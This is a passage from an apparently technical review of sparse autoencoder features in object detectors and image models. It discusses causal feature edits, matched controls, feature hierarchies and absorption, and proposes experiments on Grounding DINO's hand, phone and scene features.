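Editing activations in the decoder leaves the query slots in place, so the same slot can be compared before and after the edit. Editing the image can change which 900 positions become queries, so predictions have to be matched by box overlap instead.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) suggests a way to tell a targeted effect from general damage. In data with known features, it divides the drop in the intended feature's output by the average absolute change in the other features' outputs. For a detector, we could divide the drop in the phone score by the average absolute change in the other 79 class scores. If the phone score falls by 0.8 and the others move by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 8. A ratio near 1 would mean the edit changes the phone score about as much as it changes the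 other scores on average.

One essential control is to make the same edit with random features that are active on the same query at about the same strength. Without that matching, the control tests almost nothing. With 4,096 features and $k = 32$, a feature picked at random is inactive more than 99% of the time, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing.

The other control is a run in which the SAE reconstructs the query without any feature being changed. If the experiment leaves out the reconstruction error, this run is the right baseline, because a comparison with the original detector's score would include the effect of that error in the feature's measured effect. If the experiment adds the error back, this run should reproduce the original output exactly, so a difference would point to a mistake in the code.

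### What edits have done in image models

The evidence on such edits comes from models other than Grounding DINO. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP and found a feature for blue feathers. When they suppressed that feature in a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier on top of CLIP changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, they suppressed a sand feature across a whole picture, and a simple segmentation layer relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water" while the labels elsewhere stayed much the same.

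Both changes are what one would predict from the features' names, which is better evidence than a random change of label would be. But the researchers found the features by browsing and chose which examples to present. They don't report a success rate over many pictures or a comparison with equally strong random features, so the examples show that such edits can work, but not how often.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared image edits and activation edits on the same features. It studied a classifier that recognises 70 aircraft families with 92% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on activations from the classifier's last 7 by 7 grid and picked eight features for things like landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. Sharma tested each feature on the 50 patches where it fired most strongly.

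| Edit | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Zero a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

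The features are active in regions that the classifier needs, but removing a feature has little effect. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several features and positions. That is reasonable, but the comparison with blurring is uneven. The larger blur covers up to nine of the 49 positions and weakens everything visible there, including parts unrelated to the feature. The classifier also averages the 49 positions before deciding, which heavily dilutes a change at any one of them. Sharma apparently chose the random features without requiring them to be active, which would explain why their effect is almost exactly zero.

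If a hand feature in a detector behaved like this, blurring the hand would change the phone detection, but zeroing the feature would not. It would then make sense to zero all the features matched to hands before deciding that the detector doesn't use them.

### Two studies of driving models

Driving models show more clearly how activation edits affect behaviour. Motzkus and Bernhard set three SAE features in the driving model GTRS to zero. They chose one because it lowered several of the model's scores and the other two because they were closely related to the first. With the SAE inserted, zeroing the features raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. They also report that the unmodified model scored 0.524, so inserting the SAE had lowered the score by 0.028, and the net gain over the original model was 0.069.

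The car became more cautious. Its score for staying on the drivable area improved most, from 0.746 to 0.875, but its score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Motzkus and Bernhard don't compare this with zeroing three other features of similar strength, so many other disturbances might have the same effect on this planner.

As in Dreyer and colleagues' detectors, how strongly a feature fired was a poor guide to its role. In one scene, the model chose a path straight ahead, and a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against that path.

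Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) combined image edits with feature edits in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Their planner uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route, and gathers them in a single query. An image-editing model turned green lights red or added stop signs or pedestrians, while the other inputs stayed fixed. In one example, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop, and a small set of SAE features changed strongly.

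They then took the features that responded most to each image edit and amplified them one at a time, to see whether a feature activated by a red light also makes the car brake. The direction was as expected in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues describe the alignment as consistently positive but moderate. It is weak, because guessing would get the direction right about half the time and a correlation of 0.172 accounts for only 3% of the variation. They acknowledge that flawed image edits may explain some of the mismatch. Still, this is the most direct comparison available, and a feature's response to the image was a poor guide to its effect on braking.

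They also ran 9,000 pictures with every combination of three routes and two motion histories, and measured how much of the variation in the SAE's activations came from each input. The picture alone accounted for 14%, and its interaction with the other inputs for another 19%. The remaining two thirds depended only on route and motion. This method would transfer well to Grounding DINO, where running each photograph with several prompts would show how much of the variation in a hand feature's activation depends on the words.

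### Association and effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why a feature strongly associated with a model's output can have little effect on it. Suppose a model stores the same quantity in two places and uses only the second to compute its output. The first copy predicts the output perfectly, but editing it does nothing. In a detector, a hand feature and a feature for held phones could be related in this way. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit pushes activations in a direction in which the observed ones never vary, observations can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect without some assumption about how the model responds.

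Their experiments concern language models only. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature with the strongest association barely changed that probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate a wider pattern. For features with large regression coefficients, the coefficient typically overstated the effect of a small edit by a factor of more than a hundred.

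A better prediction comes from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output $F$ is to each number in the activation:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_i' - z_i)\; d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

Across four language models, the gradient predicted the right sign for 91–97% of ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The regression scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It used only the last position in the text, and many features were active only at earlier positions.

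Nobody has measured this gap in a detector, but the gradient would still be useful there. One backward pass from a phone's score estimates the effect of every feature active on that query, and researchers can then concentrate real edits on the features with the largest estimates. Motzkus and Bernhard screened features in a similar way before measuring effects directly. The estimate is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the estimate failed in most cases.

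### A full test of the hand shortcut

Nandigramwar and colleagues suspected that hands lead Grounding DINO to report phones that aren't there. Testing this properly requires editing both the images and the features for the same photographs.

1. Photograph 200 scenes from a tripod, each with a phone in a stand and a hand gripping it. Take four versions of each: hand and phone, hand only (in the same grip), phone only, and neither. The stand matters because a phone held in mid-air has nowhere to go when the hand leaves. Real photographs also avoid traces of an image generator.
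2. Use COCO's class list as the prompt throughout, and mark the place where the phone is or would be.
3. Check that the hand feature fires in both versions with a hand and in neither of the others. If it doesn't, it isn't a hand feature, and the rest of the test is about something else.
4. Run each version with the feature on and off, editing every query whose box overlaps the marked place. With a hand in the picture, "on" means unedited and "off" means zero. Without a hand, "off" means unedited and "on" means the feature's typical activation on hands.
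5. Count how often the detector reports a phone at the marked place, above a threshold fixed in advance. Repeat all the edits with matched random features, and run the reconstruction alone.

Collecting only photographs in which the detector already detects a phantom phone would be a mistake, because many of those detections will be just above the threshold and almost any disturbance would remove them.

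The table gives four possible outcomes. **All its numbers are invented** and are percentages of the 200 scenes in which the detector reports a phone.

| Hand | Phone | Feature | Shortcut through this feature | Shortcut by another route | No shortcut | Edit damages the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | on | 92 | 92 | 82 | 92 |
| yes | yes | off | 82 | 91 | 81 | 60 |
| yes | no | on | 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
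| yes | no | off | 8 | 29 | 5 | 12 |
| no | yes | on | 90 | 81 | 81 | 50 |
| no | yes | off | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| no | no | on | 22 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| no | no | off | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The detector uses this feature as a shortcut from hands to phones. Adding an empty hand raises the rate of false phone detections from 4% to 30%, and switching the feature off removes 22 of those 26 points. Switching it on without a hand also produces false detections. With 200 scenes, the standard error of the 26-point difference is about 3.5 points if we treat the versions as independent, so chance wouldn't explain it. The hand also helps the detector find real phones, which it detects 92% of the time with a hand and 80% without. Removing the feature would therefore reduce false detections but also make the detector miss some real phones.

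The empty hand has the same effect, but the feature has almost none, which suggests that the shortcut takes another route. The detector may use other hand features, or a later layer may detect the hand from the image again. The next step is to zero the whole group of hand features at more than one layer.

False phone detections are equally rare with and without a hand, so the detector isn't using the hand as a shortcut. The feature and the label may have occurred together in COCO simply because people hold phones.

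*The edit damages the query.* This makes the feature look like a shortcut, because switching it off reduces phantom phones from 30% to 12%. But switching it off also loses a third of the real phones, and switching it on lowers detections instead of raising them. Editing matched random features would produce similar losses.

In either of the first two outcomes, the detector's shortcut could still be mistaking curled fingers for a phone rather than using the hand as context. A fifth version of each scene, with an open hand lying next to the empty stand, would help distinguish the two. Both the open and closed hands should produce phantom phones if the detector uses the hand as context, but only the closed hand should if it confuses shapes. Repeating the scenes with a knife in place of the phone would show whether the effect extends to other things people hold.

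### Swapping the background

A feature such as "people playing outdoors" can be tested by changing the place while keeping the people, then changing the people while keeping the place. This works better than removing an object, which is a poor test because no single object defines a scene. The table gives the expected responses of three features that could all have the same top-activating boxes.

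| Picture | Playing outdoors | People playing | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in a park | fires | fires | fires |
| The same players in a sports hall | silent | fires | silent |
| The same players on a beach | fires | fires | silent |
| People standing in the same park | silent | silent | fires |
| The park without people | silent | silent | fires |

Researchers can make the new pictures by cutting the players out along COCO's outlines and pasting them onto other photographs, at a plausible size and in similar light. Pasting may disturb the feature, so the players should also be pasted onto a photograph of a second park. In an invented example, a feature fires on 80% of the original pictures, 60% of those with a new park and 15% of those with a sports hall. Changing the kind of place then accounts for 45 points of the drop, and pasting or the change of park for the other 20.

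The experiment should report results separately for the players' queries and for other objects, such as a ball or a bench. A person's box usually includes some grass, so a feature that fires only on people may still be responding to the background at the edge of the box.

COCO has no class for parks or play, so no class score directly matches the feature when its activation is edited. The most informative outputs are the scores for objects that often appear in these scenes, such as frisbees, kites and sports balls. If zeroing the feature lowers the score of a frisbee in a park but zeroing matched random features doesn't, the detector uses that feature to recognise frisbees. Switching the feature on for a frisbee on a sofa would then test whether it can raise the score without the park.

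## Testing whether the features form a hierarchy

If those tests show that a detector has reliable features for hands, dogs, animals and people playing outdoors, then it has features at several levels of concept. Whether they form a hierarchy also depends on how they relate to one another. If "dog" belongs under "animal", the animal feature should fire on every box where the dog feature fires, and on every box where a cat or horse feature fires.

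Scores for single features can hide gaps in the hierarchy. Suppose an animal feature fires on only 5% of the boxes around dogs but on 90% of the boxes around other animals. If dogs make up a tenth of the animal boxes, the feature's recall is still 81.5%, so it looks like a good animal feature. Researchers have looked for such gaps in language models and image encoders, but apparently not yet in a box detector.

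### Requirements for parents and children

Most claims that SAE features form a hierarchy have rested on a few selected examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven requirements for a hierarchy and a way to measure each without human labels. In the table, $a_p$ is the activation of the parent feature (such as "animal") and $a_c$ is the activation of a child feature (such as "dog").

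| Requirement | What it means for animals and dogs | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable features | people recognise both concepts | MonoSemanticity score, as a stand-in |
| More specific children | "dog" is narrower than "animal" | share of pairs in which the child has the higher MonoSemanticity score |
| Similar siblings | dogs, cats and horses have something in common | average similarity between the children's top images |
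| Implication | the animal feature fires whenever the dog feature does | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ |
| Dominance | the animal feature fires at least as strongly as the dog feature | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ |
| Frequent refinement | when the animal feature fires, at least one child usually does too | $P(\text{any child fires} \mid a_p > 0)$ |
| Consistent strength | the animal feature fires more strongly when its children do | rank correlation of $a_p$ with the strongest child's activation, where any child fires |

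The second measure assumes that narrower concepts tend to have higher MonoSemanticity scores. Grandien and colleagues checked this on ImageNet's human-made class hierarchy, treating each class as a perfect feature. The child class scored higher than its parent in 94% of pairs. Real features are noisier, and a child feature can look broader than its parent just because it is incoherent.

Dominance is the most debatable requirement. The argument for it is that any evidence for a dog is also evidence for an animal. Grandien and colleagues expect it to hold only on average, since a picture can show an egg clearly while leaving it uncertain whether a chicken laid it. But activations measure lengths along directions in the network's activation space, and these lengths need not be comparable as degrees of confidence. If the part of a vector that distinguishes dogs from other animals is longer than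 the part all animals share, dominance fails even though both features work properly, a problem the correlation doesn't have.

### Building a graph from firing rates

An ordinary SAE provides only a list of features, so someone has to work out which are parents and which are children. Grandien and colleagues used a method from Wittenmayer and others, which measures how much of a possible child's firing happens while the possible parent also fires:

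$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\; a_p(x) > 0,\; a_c(x) > 0} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\; a_c(x) > 0} a_c(x)}$$

They drew an arrow from parent to child if $C_{pc}$ was at least 0.9. Suppose the dog feature's activations add up to 1,000 over all images, and 940 of that comes from images on which the animal feature also fires. Then $C_{pc}$ is 0.94, so an arrow runs from "animal" to "dog". No arrow runs the other way, because most of the animal feature's activation comes from images without dogs.

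The researchers used 500,000 images to build the graph and another 500,000 to score it. They left out features that fired on fewer than 20 images, very small groups, and features with so many children that they probably fire on almost everything. They also removed direct arrows between features already linked through an intermediate one, such as an arrow from "animal" to "corgi" when "animal" leads to "dog" and "dog" leads to "corgi".

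The threshold ensures that every pair in the graph scores well on implication, so a high implication score is not a finding. A more serious problem is that things can occur together without one being a kind of the other. Nearly all of COCO's surfboards appear with a person, but few of its people appear with a surfboard. Accurate whole-image features for the two would therefore produce an arrow from "person" to "surfboard". Pictures of surfboards resemble one another more than pictures of people do, so the pair would probably also pass the specificity test. Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow looser relations than is-a, such as "tennis racket" under "tennis", but a surfboard is not a specific aspect of a person.

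*Tree SAE* (2026) adds a condition that might exclude such pairs. The directions of both features must help to rebuild the child's concept:

$$S = \min\big(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\big)$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child and parent features, and $d_c^{*}$ is the true direction of the child's concept. Suppose the true direction for dogs is (0.8, 0.6), the dog feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the animal feature's is (1, 0). The dot products of the true direction with the dog and animal features' directions are 0.96 and 0.80, so $S$ is 0.80. If the true direction for surfboards is at right angles to the person feature's direction, $S$ is 0 and the pair fails. In practice the true direction is unknown and has to be estimated. An estimate that averages whole photographs of surfboards would include the surfers, so the pair could pass wrongly. Using vectors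 for single boxes should reduce this error.

### Hard and soft absorption

The gap in the animal feature at the start of this section is an example of feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a new feature for that name fired instead.

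Sparsity encourages solutions in which a general feature, such as one for animals, is inactive on specific cases, such as dogs. Suppose a dog's activation is (1, 1), where the first number represents what all animals share and the second what is special to dogs. Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it perfectly, but both have to be active. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it just as well and leaves room for another feature somewhere else. The animal feature is then not needed for dogs and can stay inactive.

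The opposite can also happen, with one general feature replacing several specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calls this absorption too and calculates when it pays. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are present at once, and each differs from their shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. Using only the shared feature leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$ but needs $k - 1$ fewer active features. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, the shared feature alone is cheaper when

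$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten. A single child has no boundary, because the shared feature saves nothing. This kind of merging may be less common in a detector's queries, because a query usually describes one object, while a photograph may contain several kinds of animal.

Zhang tested the prediction on the small language model Pythia-160m, using families of related words from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. The results were nearly as strong on families that Zhang had set aside for the final test, and none of 500 versions with randomised siblings matched them. The same control would suit a detector, whose features could be grouped at random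 to see how often the random groups pass.

In hard absorption, the parent feature does not fire when the child does. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly. The table shows both forms for four dog pictures, on which the dog feature fires at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| | Animal feature | Implication | Dominance | Correlation |
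|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft absorption | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Hard absorption | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 |

With soft absorption, the parent is always active, so implication is perfect. But the parent is at least as strong as the child on only two of the four pictures, and the two activations move in exactly opposite directions. Counting animals by keeping only parent activations above 2.5 would therefore miss the two clearest dogs.

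Dominance is perfect in the last row because it counts only the pictures on which both features fire. That pair would never enter the graph, since its $C_{pc}$ is (1 + 2) / 10 = 0.3. The graph can therefore contain plenty of soft absorption but little hard absorption, and a missing arrow may mean that two concepts are unrelated or that one feature has absorbed the other's cases.

### Results from three image models

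Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on web photographs, with about 6,100 features each. They used whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, and patch vectors from Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. The table gives the number of features in each graph, with its maximum depth in brackets, averaged over three runs. Features at the top have a depth of 1.

| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
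|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 (3.7) | 833 (4.7) | 854 (3.0) |
| Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 (2.7) | 465 (2.7) | 1,096 (3.0) |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 (3.0) | 428 (2.0) | 639 (3.0) |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 (5.7) | 1,976 (6.3) | 2,905 (4.7) |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 (2.0) | 6,137 (2.0) | 6,137 (2.0) |

Most of these graphs are shallower than their maximum depth suggests. In the TopK graph for CLIP, only 80 of the 2,120 features lie below the second level. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels is the exception, with 1,147 features below that level. The sixth type, which uses matching pursuit, produced an empty graph on CLIP. On Gemma-4, it produced a single parent with its children in two of three runs and nothing in the third.

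Even the plain TopK SAE had many sensible groups on CLIP. Its children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and children seldom fired when their parent did. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity did better on both counts. This may be because its training includes rebuilding each vector with anything from 64 to all 6,144 features active, so the limit on active features doesn't always force a choice between parent and child. Soft absorption remained a problem for every type of SAE. Although the average correlation between parent and child strengths was above zero, a substantial number of parents in each SAE got weaker as their children got stronger.

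Some of the extra depth may come from redundant features. Suppose three features for tennis fire on 100, 85 and 72 pictures, each set contained in the one before. They would form a chain of three levels, although all three represent the same concept. About 1,700 features of the deep Matryoshka SAE on CLIP, roughly half of its graph, overlapped with their closest sibling on more than half of the pictures that activated either one. Grandien and colleagues describe these features as potentially redundant, and the overlap was most common at the lower levels. The pictures also became clearly more specific between the first and second levels, but not much more specific after that.

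Two examples from this SAE show how mixed the relations are. The "birds" group contains various kinds of bird, including chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also contains angels, presumably because they have wings. A hen is a kind of chicken, but an egg isn't, and an angel isn't a bird. The "pool" group contains swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These don't all look alike, but they share a word in the captions CLIP learned from. Grounding DINO also learns from text, so a group of its features could likewise reflect the English language more than anything visible in the photographs.

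The comparison has no untrained baseline. The random scores come from randomly chosen images, features or pairs, so it isn't clear how many arrows an SAE with random weights would produce. The graphs were similar in size across the three runs, but they may not have contained the same parents and children.

### Agreement with human taxonomies

Two teams compared features with taxonomies that people had made, and both report agreement. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE with 12,288 features on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, which also contains broader categories such as "bird". For each feature, the researchers listed the classes on which it fired, found the narrowest category that contains them all, and calculated

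$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the feature fires}}{\text{classes in that category}}.$$

One feature at layer 24 fired on seven of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. At layer 36, 90 features completely covered a category of two or more classes, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays as one group. This is good evidence that some features match broad categories, although they make up under 1% of that SAE's features. Small categories are also easier to cover. A feature covers "whale" by firing on just the grey whale and the killer whale, but it would have to fire on more than a hundred breeds to cover "dog".

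The count of high-coverage features across all layers given earlier comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, a later paper by the same team. It is less useful than the count of 90 broad features, because a feature that fires on a single class automatically has a coverage of 1. Coverage shows how broad a feature is, but a hierarchy also requires links between broad and narrow features. Neither count shows that the whale feature has a killer-whale feature below it, or that the two fire together.

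Pach and colleagues tested whether the order of features in a Matryoshka SAE follows the biological classification of species. They used iNaturalist photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, and gave the SAE nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and found the deepest level of the classification that each pair of species shared. A depth of 2 means the same phylum, and 3 the same class.

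| Group of features | Average shared depth | Average MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Second | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Third | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Narrowest | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the two hierarchies can align, but the trend supports this only weakly. If the groups matched the levels of the classification, the average depth should rise by about 1 from each group to the next, but it rises by only 0.73 from the first group to the last and falls between the first two. The broadest group has only three features, so its average of 3.33 is unreliable, but those features look much narrower than kingdoms. Pach and colleagues report no figure for random images or an untrained SAE. As with coverage, a rising average across groups doesn't show that any particular narrow feature belongs under a particular broad one.

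### Autoencoders designed for hierarchies

Papers introducing hierarchical SAEs make stronger claims. Bussmann and colleagues generated data from a small tree in which a child concept could appear only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent feature stopped firing when a child feature fired, while their Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost perfectly. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than other SAEs but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. This is fair evidence that nested dictionaries reduce hard absorption, but it carries over to images only in part. On CLIP, Grandien and colleagues also found less absorption with nested dictionary sizes, but the child features were more specific than their parents only about as often as chance would predict.

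In the H-SAE, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, made the hierarchy part of the network. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature is active:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in S} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

$S$ is the set of active top-level features. $V_j$ projects the activation into a space of a few dimensions, $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ keeps one child feature there, and $U_j$ projects the result back. The design is based on a finding that language models represent "corgi" roughly as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

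On Gemma 2-2B, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE and had less absorption. It also used more similar features for a sentence and its translation. Between English and French, 8.4 of a possible 16 features differed, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE. The evidence that it learns a hierarchy of meanings consists mostly of examples, such as a marriage feature with child features for divorce and engagement. Some of the examples aren't is-a relations. Muchane and colleagues mention "Stanford" under "Bay Area", but Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area.

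A child feature in an H-SAE can fire only when its parent does, so their firing together isn't evidence that their meanings are related. When Grandien and colleagues trained H-SAEs on images, the children were almost never more specific than their parents. For example, one parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most strongly activated one of its children had no visible theme. Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor child features. Scale may also have mattered, because they used 361 parents and at most a few million images, whereas Muchane and colleagues used up to about 16,000 parents and a billion activation vectors.

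Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, argue that parent and child directions should be at right angles, while features on the same level may overlap. Their matching-pursuit SAE encourages this by choosing its features one at a time. On artificial trees with overlapping features on the same level, it preserved the structure best, and existing designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not recover it faithfully. Bussmann and colleagues' SAE had succeeded on a different tree. Both results are consistent with Hindupur and colleagues' argument that an SAE finds the structures its design assumes. For CLIP and DINOv2, Costa and colleagues report that their SAE finds features an ordinary encoder misses, but that alone does not show that the features form a taxonomy.

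The way matching pursuit chooses features may explain the empty graph on CLIP. Suppose the animal feature's direction is (1, 0), the dog feature's is (0.6, 0.8), and a dog's activation is (3, 4). The readings are 3 for "animal" and 5 for "dog". A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ keeps both. Matching pursuit picks "dog", subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and has nothing left for "animal". If the dog feature had learned only what distinguishes dogs from other animals, (0, 1), both would fire. So the empty graph shows that parents and children rarely fired together, but the features could still be related in other ways. Grandien and colleagues built a graph for this SAE with another measure of similarity between features, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the graph's pairs.

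### Is-a and part-whole tests for a detector

These results all concern is-a relations (a dog is an animal) or looser general-to-specific ones, and none comes from a detector. Is-a relations would be fairly easy to test on Grounding DINO's queries, because COCO labels ten kinds of animal. Researchers could report how often the animal feature fires on boxes of each kind, which would show whether it misses dogs, for example. They could then correlate its strength with that of the dog, cat and horse features.

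Grounding DINO also makes it possible to test the features' effects, because the prompt can include both "animal" and "dog". Zeroing the dog feature on a dog's query should lower the score for "dog" and leave the score for "animal" mostly unchanged. But a feature's effect may be broader than the concept it represents. Pach and colleagues mention that turning up a golden-retriever feature in an image encoder can make LLaVA, a vision-language model, write about dogs in general. They suspect that the language model may distinguish breeds less finely than the SAE does.

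Hands and people need a different test, because the hand feature should fire on a small box inside the person's. A graph of features that fire on the same box could miss this pair entirely. IoU doesn't help either, since it is close to zero for a small box inside a large one. A better measure is

$$\text{containment} = \frac{\text{area of the part's box that lies inside the whole's box}}{\text{area of the part's box}},$$

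which is 1 for any hand that lies entirely inside the person's box. The test could then go like this:

1. Take photographs with labelled parts, such as those in ADE20K, and keep the prompt fixed. Choose the hand and person features on half of the photographs.
2. In the other half, find every box on which the hand feature fires. Count how many have a containment of at least 0.9 in a box on which the person feature fires.
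3. Repeat the count with randomly placed boxes of the same sizes in the same photographs, since a large person box contains many things by chance.

If the counts were 88% for hand boxes and 35% for random ones, the two features would have the right spatial relation. That still wouldn't show that the detector treats the hand as part of the person, because phones that people are holding would also pass the test. If both features are accurate, the hand boxes will lie inside the person boxes because people have hands, even if nothing in the network connects the two features.

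A stricter test uses photographs of two people standing so close together that one person's hand lies inside both of their boxes. The test needs a feature that fires on a person's query when that person has a visible hand. In the chosen photographs, this feature fires on both people's queries, and the hand's owner has their other hand hidden. The tester then paints over the hand in both boxes and checks on which person's query the feature stops firing. The table gives invented numbers for 200 such photographs.

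| Painted over | Feature stops firing on the owner's query | Feature stops firing on the other person's query |
|---|---|---|
| The hand | 60% | 15% |
| A patch of the same size, also inside both boxes | 12% | 11% |

Here the detector connects the hand with its owner. Both boxes contain the hand, so containment can't explain the difference, and damage from the painting accounts for only about 12 points. If the feature had stopped firing on 40% of both people's queries, that would mean it responds to a hand in the box regardless of whose hand it is.

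The test is worth repeating with wheels and cars, because COCO often labels a person as present when only a hand is visible. A person feature may therefore fire on the hand's own box for reasons unrelated to parts. A lone wheel is less likely to be labeled "car", and parked cars often have overlapping boxes.

Neither test applies to playing outdoors, because a ball is not a kind of play and can lie outside every player's box. A test for this concept has to check whether the activity feature depends on the people, the ball and the setting together, which requires changing each one separately, as in the background swaps described earlier.
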